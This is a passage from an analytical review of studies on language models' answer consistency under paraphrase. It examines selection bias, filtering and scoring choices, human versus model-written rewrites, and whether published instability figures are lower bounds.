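| MathQA | 18,542 | 7,140 | 39% |
| Total | 31,610 | 10,274 | 33% |

By Choi's definition, Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent on a third of the questions in the original pool but on every question in the benchmark. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to train models or expose weaknesses, but the benchmark can't measure how often a model is inconsistent on ordinary questions.

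Using Llama-3.1-8B's failures to choose the questions also distorts comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of the ten models Choi tested, even though it got 74% of the mathematics questions right and Mistral 7B got only 34%. Choi cites the improvement from Llama's 8-billion to its 70-billion-parameter version as evidence that consistency grows with size, but some of that improvement must come from how the questions were chosen.

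Choi's rule, which requires eight right answers out of eight, also keeps questions where wording had no effect. Suppose the judge has a 95% chance of being right in each order, whatever the wording. It will get all eight right on a given wording 66% of the time, so the rule would keep 67% of such questions.

The rule also makes invalid rewrites more common among the questions it keeps. Suppose 5% of all questions have an invalid rewrite, and the judge is inconsistent on 80% of those and 30% of the rest. The rule would keep 32.5% of all questions, as it did in practice, but 12% of the kept questions would have an invalid rewrite.

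An older study, *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), corrected for its own selection, which shows how large the effect can be. Its dataset, ParaNLU, contains rewrites of 1,000 short reasoning problems. In a quarter of the problems, a model chooses the more plausible explanation for two events. In the rest, it decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

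They define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model's answers to two rewrites of the same problem are both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's rewrites that the model gets right, the consistency is

P_C = 1 − 2 · E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E is the average over problems. In the invented test with five questions, θ(1 − θ) averages 0.16, so the consistency is 68%. This measure doesn't grow steadily with the number of rewrites, but it does depend on accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy can't score below 68%, and one with 95% accuracy can't score below 90.5%.

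Srikanth and colleagues chose problems to cover RoBERTa's full range of confidence, so their sample had an unusually large share of problems that were hard for this early language model. In the sample, RoBERTa's results differed between two rewrites of the same problem 24–30% of the time, depending on the type of problem. After the researchers reweighted the sample to match the full test sets, the range fell to 8–14%.

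The correction was much smaller for DeBERTa, a related model. Before the correction, it looked more consistent than RoBERTa on all four types of problem, but afterwards it looked less consistent on three. RoParQ has no such correction.

### Answer changes that a test can miss

A strict filter can lower the measured inconsistency rate by discarding valid rewrites that differ a lot from the original. Srikanth and colleagues tried checking whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other, as Faghih and colleagues did, and found this too strict. In one of their problems, learning that a man got a discount makes it more likely that he is smiling. They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a rewrite because it supports the same conclusion. A two-way check should reject it, since he could have got a discount without a coupon.

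The two sentences have different meanings but lead to the same answer, so that rejection is a mistake only if a rewrite may change the meaning as long as it keeps the answer.

Automatic filters also let bad rewrites through. *Say It Another Way* compared its filter with human judgments of whether each rewrite followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. For changes between active and passive voice, people approved only 43% of the rewrites the filter accepted, and the filter rejected 28% of the rewrites that people approved. The filter did much better on rewrites in a formal style, where people approved 93% of the ones it accepted and it rejected 10% of the ones they approved.

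If no rewrite of a question passed the filter, the researchers kept the original wording in the reworded test. This lowers the measured effect, because an unchanged question can't reveal sensitivity to rewording. If 20% of the questions stayed the same, a true drop of 5 points would appear as 4.

Marking answers only as right or wrong also lowers the measured rate, because it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows what Faghih and colleagues found when they also compared the numerical answers. Each figure is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings give different results.

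| Model | GSM8K, right or wrong | GSM8K, exact answer | MATH-500, right or wrong | MATH-500, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 9% | 11% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 35% |
| Llama-3 8B | 17% | 29% | 11% | 45% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 23% | 42% | 13% | 31% |

Weak models have more wrong answers to switch between, so marking answers only as right or wrong understates their inconsistency the most. On MATH-500, Llama-3 8B looks about four times as inconsistent as GPT-4.1 when answers are marked right or wrong, and nine times when the exact answers are compared. Some of the extra changes found by comparing exact answers may be scoring errors.

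Faghih and colleagues may also have removed real changes by discarding disputed marks. On the factual benchmarks, four models marked each reply, and a mark counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both OpenAI models. This is probably why the TruthfulQA results for Qwen-3 1.7B cover 385 of the 511 questions. Requiring agreement reduces scoring errors, but vague or half-right replies are the hardest to mark, and a model may well give more of them when its answers are unstable.

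### Are model-written rewrites easier?

If models process text in their own style more easily, tests that use model-written rewrites will understate how much human wording affects the models. Romanou and colleagues suggested something similar to explain why paraphrasing sometimes raised accuracy.

ParaNLU allows a direct comparison between 7,782 rewrites by paid online workers and 7,295 generated by two programs, one of them a version of GPT-3. One of the researchers checked every rewrite. Three other people also judged a sample of 100 human-written ones, and agreement among the four was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

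Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa was more consistent on model-written rewrites for three of the four types of problem, all except the type that gives a conclusion and a new fact but no background situation. They conclude that tests based only on automatic rewrites can be misleading.

The human rewrites were also further in meaning from the originals. Their similarity scores averaged 59–67 depending on the type of problem, compared with 67–76 for the model-written rewrites. The workers saw the whole problem and could add details that fitted it, while the programs saw only the sentence to reword. RoBERTa's lower consistency may therefore be due to larger changes in content rather than human style. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the human rewrites were also further from the originals in the type of problem where consistency was no lower.

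Yu and colleagues found that rewrites that made Qwen2.5-3B fail were similar in length and grammatical depth to those that did not, so a rewrite can be difficult for a model without being complicated.

ParaNLU is weak evidence about current chatbots, which are far more capable than RoBERTa. It also can't show whether a model does better on its own rewrites, because RoBERTa wrote none of them. The more recent evidence on this is indirect. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewrites and was also one of the models tested. Its mismatch rate was lower than GPT-4.1's on three benchmarks and higher on TruthfulQA. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the difference was only four questions and one question. Its average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.3 points under rewording, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4.1, so it had no clear advantage on its own rewrites.

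*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* used two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one paraphrasing the questions and the other answering them. Accuracy on science questions fell by 6 to 10 points, whichever model answered. These drops are larger than for most models in the Faghih study, but a small model may produce more invalid rewrites.

Mizrahi and colleagues also tested some instructions written by people. They measured how closely model rankings agreed across different wordings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.68 on the benchmark with human-written instructions, and 0.47 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks with model-written instructions. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that human wording is consistently harder.

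### Controlled and uncontrolled rewrites

The 2025 study *Say It Another Way* tested whether it matters how precisely the paraphrasing model is told what to change. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced controlled rewrites by making five specific changes: different prepositions, synonyms, a change of voice, a formal style, and African American English. Each also wrote five uncontrolled paraphrases without further guidance. Nine small open models then answered questions from BBQ and MMLU.

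Controlled and uncontrolled rewrites had similar overall effects. Relative to accuracy on the original wording, the largest change on BBQ was 1.2% with controlled rewrites and 1.8% with uncontrolled ones. On MMLU, the largest changes were 2.2% and 3.8%.

Separating the results by type of rewrite showed more gains and losses that cancelled out. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by only 0.12% across all the controlled rewrites, but it rose by 1.92% with the formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For Gemma3-12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy on MMLU's abstract algebra questions by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it on econometrics by 5.56%.

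Some of the large swings may be noise, though the averages support the researchers' conclusion that controlled rewrites reveal weaknesses that uncontrolled ones hide. Each controlled type combines two rewrites per question, while the uncontrolled average combines ten, which smooths out more variation. The MMLU subjects are also small, with about 100 questions in abstract algebra. If the model first got 50 of those right, the 12% fall would be six questions. That fall also came from voice changes, the type for which the filter accepted the most bad rewrites.

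### Are the published figures lower bounds?

Faghih and colleagues call their results "conservative lower bounds" on how unstable models are under rewording. They argue that a limited set of strictly filtered rewrites can't cover all the ways people phrase a question. This is partly right for the any-change rate, since adding valid rewrites can't lower the number of questions counted as changed.

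But these figures aren't a lower bound on brittleness, because they include some false changes. GPT-5's stricter filtering lowered GPT-4.1's mismatch rate, and 3.09% isn't a safe minimum even if that filtering wrongly rejected some valid rewrites. The study also didn't remove ambiguous questions or repeat identical prompts to measure chance variation. Some of its other choices push the figures up, such as discarding rewrites that share too many words with the original.

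The claim is more convincing for weak models because stricter filtering hardly changed their mismatch rates, and right-or-wrong marking probably misses many of their answer changes.

Faghih and colleagues also expect real users' questions to cause at least as much instability as their rewrites did. Typos and unusual phrasing could well have that effect. But two people who want the same fact often use nearly the same words, and the study removed such near-copies. Real users also leave out details, and a model may be right to answer differently when a detail is missing.
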